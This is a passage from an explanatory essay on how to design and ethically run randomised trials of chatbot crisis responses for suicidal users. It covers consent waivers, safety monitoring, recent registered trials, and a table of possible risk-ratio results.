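The outreach trial randomised people without asking them, then told those who were offered a programme that it was research and that they could refuse. US rules allow this only if a study poses minimal risk. Simon and colleagues argued that the rule concerns risk added by the study, not the danger patients were already in, and that people in usual care lost nothing. The review boards approved the plan, but the skills training appeared to increase self-harm, so the judgement that it carried minimal risk now looks doubtful. Without a trial, though, health systems might have adopted the programme anyway, and nobody would have noticed the harm.

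Chatbot companies are in a similar position each time they change a crisis response for everyone at once. Randomising who gets the change would expose fewer people to a bad update and reveal its effects. But users have not agreed to be in an experiment, and some might stop confiding in a chatbot if they learned they were in one. The US Department of Veterans Affairs treated its caring-letters project as an internal evaluation, which did not require ethics review, according to the ISRCTN trial registry. A company should not copy this approach, because it profits from the product it would be evaluating.

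An independent board should see the results as they accumulate and be able to stop the trial. In a trial this large, reviewing suicide attempts one by one cannot show what caused them, so the outreach trial planned to compare rates between groups three times a year, looking only for harm. Participants in danger still need an immediate response. In *Proactively Delivered Digital Mental Health Support for Health Care Workers*, certain words triggered automatic safety messages, and an employee assistance programme tried up to three times within three days to reach anyone who reported suicidal thoughts. A chatbot trial would need people available much sooner, because a suicidal crisis may peak within an hour.

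### Trials and proposals from 2025 and 2026

Newly registered trials are moving closer to suicide prevention, but none of those described here is designed to show whether a chatbot prevents attempts in an acute crisis. Rutgers University is testing Angel, an AI chatbot that coaches people in dialectical behaviour therapy skills. The trial plans to enrol 50 people aged 50 or over who have some suicide risk, but exclude anyone with significant intent to die within 48 hours, according to *AI-delivered DBT skills to prevent suicide in older adults with HIV*. Researchers will randomise participants between two groups, according to another listing, *HIV Suicide Prevention With AI-DBT*. At a yearly attempt rate of 7.7%, about two people in each group of 25 would attempt suicide in a year, too few to show whether Angel prevents attempts. The trial can show whether people will use Angel, which is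 its stated purpose.

ANZCTR's *TIPS*, registered in 2025, describes a four-group trial of three apps from Australia and New Zealand. The trial tests whether the apps reduce suicidal ideation in young people. It does not measure attempts, so even a good result would not show whether the apps prevent them.

Most published research on how chatbots respond to suicidal users is even further from showing whether they protect people. Of the 29 papers that Kelly and colleagues reviewed, 20 only audited replies. In its 2025 call for research on AI and mental health, OpenAI asked for work such as datasets, tests and scoring guides, or insights that could inform its safety work. These could improve replies, but they would not by themselves show what happens to users. UC Riverside (2025) argues that OpenAI's grants are too small for good research on mental health harms, because such research needs a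 series of studies, large samples, access to patients and support for participants at risk.

### What would count as protection

The clearest evidence would come from a trial that compared a chatbot behaviour with a crisis-line link alone and counted suicide attempts over a year, under a plan published in advance. The table shows four possible results if 7.7% of people given only the link attempted suicide. A risk ratio below 1 means a smaller share of people attempted suicide in the chatbot group than in the link-only group.

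| People per group | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 18,000 | 0.90 (0.84–0.97) | Evidence of protection |
| 18,000 | 0.99 (0.92–1.06) | Any benefit is probably smaller than 8% |
| 18,000 | 1.10 (1.03–1.18) | Evidence of harm |
| 1,000 | 0.90 (0.66–1.23) | Too uncertain to tell |

The first result would be convincing if severe self-harm changed in the same direction, people at high risk did not do worse, and a second trial with another product had a similar result. It would show that the chatbot protected people better than a link did, but not whether a responder would have done better. If attempts fell but users also lost contact with friends and therapists, researchers would need to follow them for longer before calling the chatbot protective.

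The second result would count against a claim of substantial protection, even if users felt much better after their conversations. That relief would still be worth having, but a company could not present it as suicide prevention. The third result would be a reason to withdraw the behaviour, even if it was popular. Researchers should not report the fourth result as evidence that the chatbot works or that it is safe.
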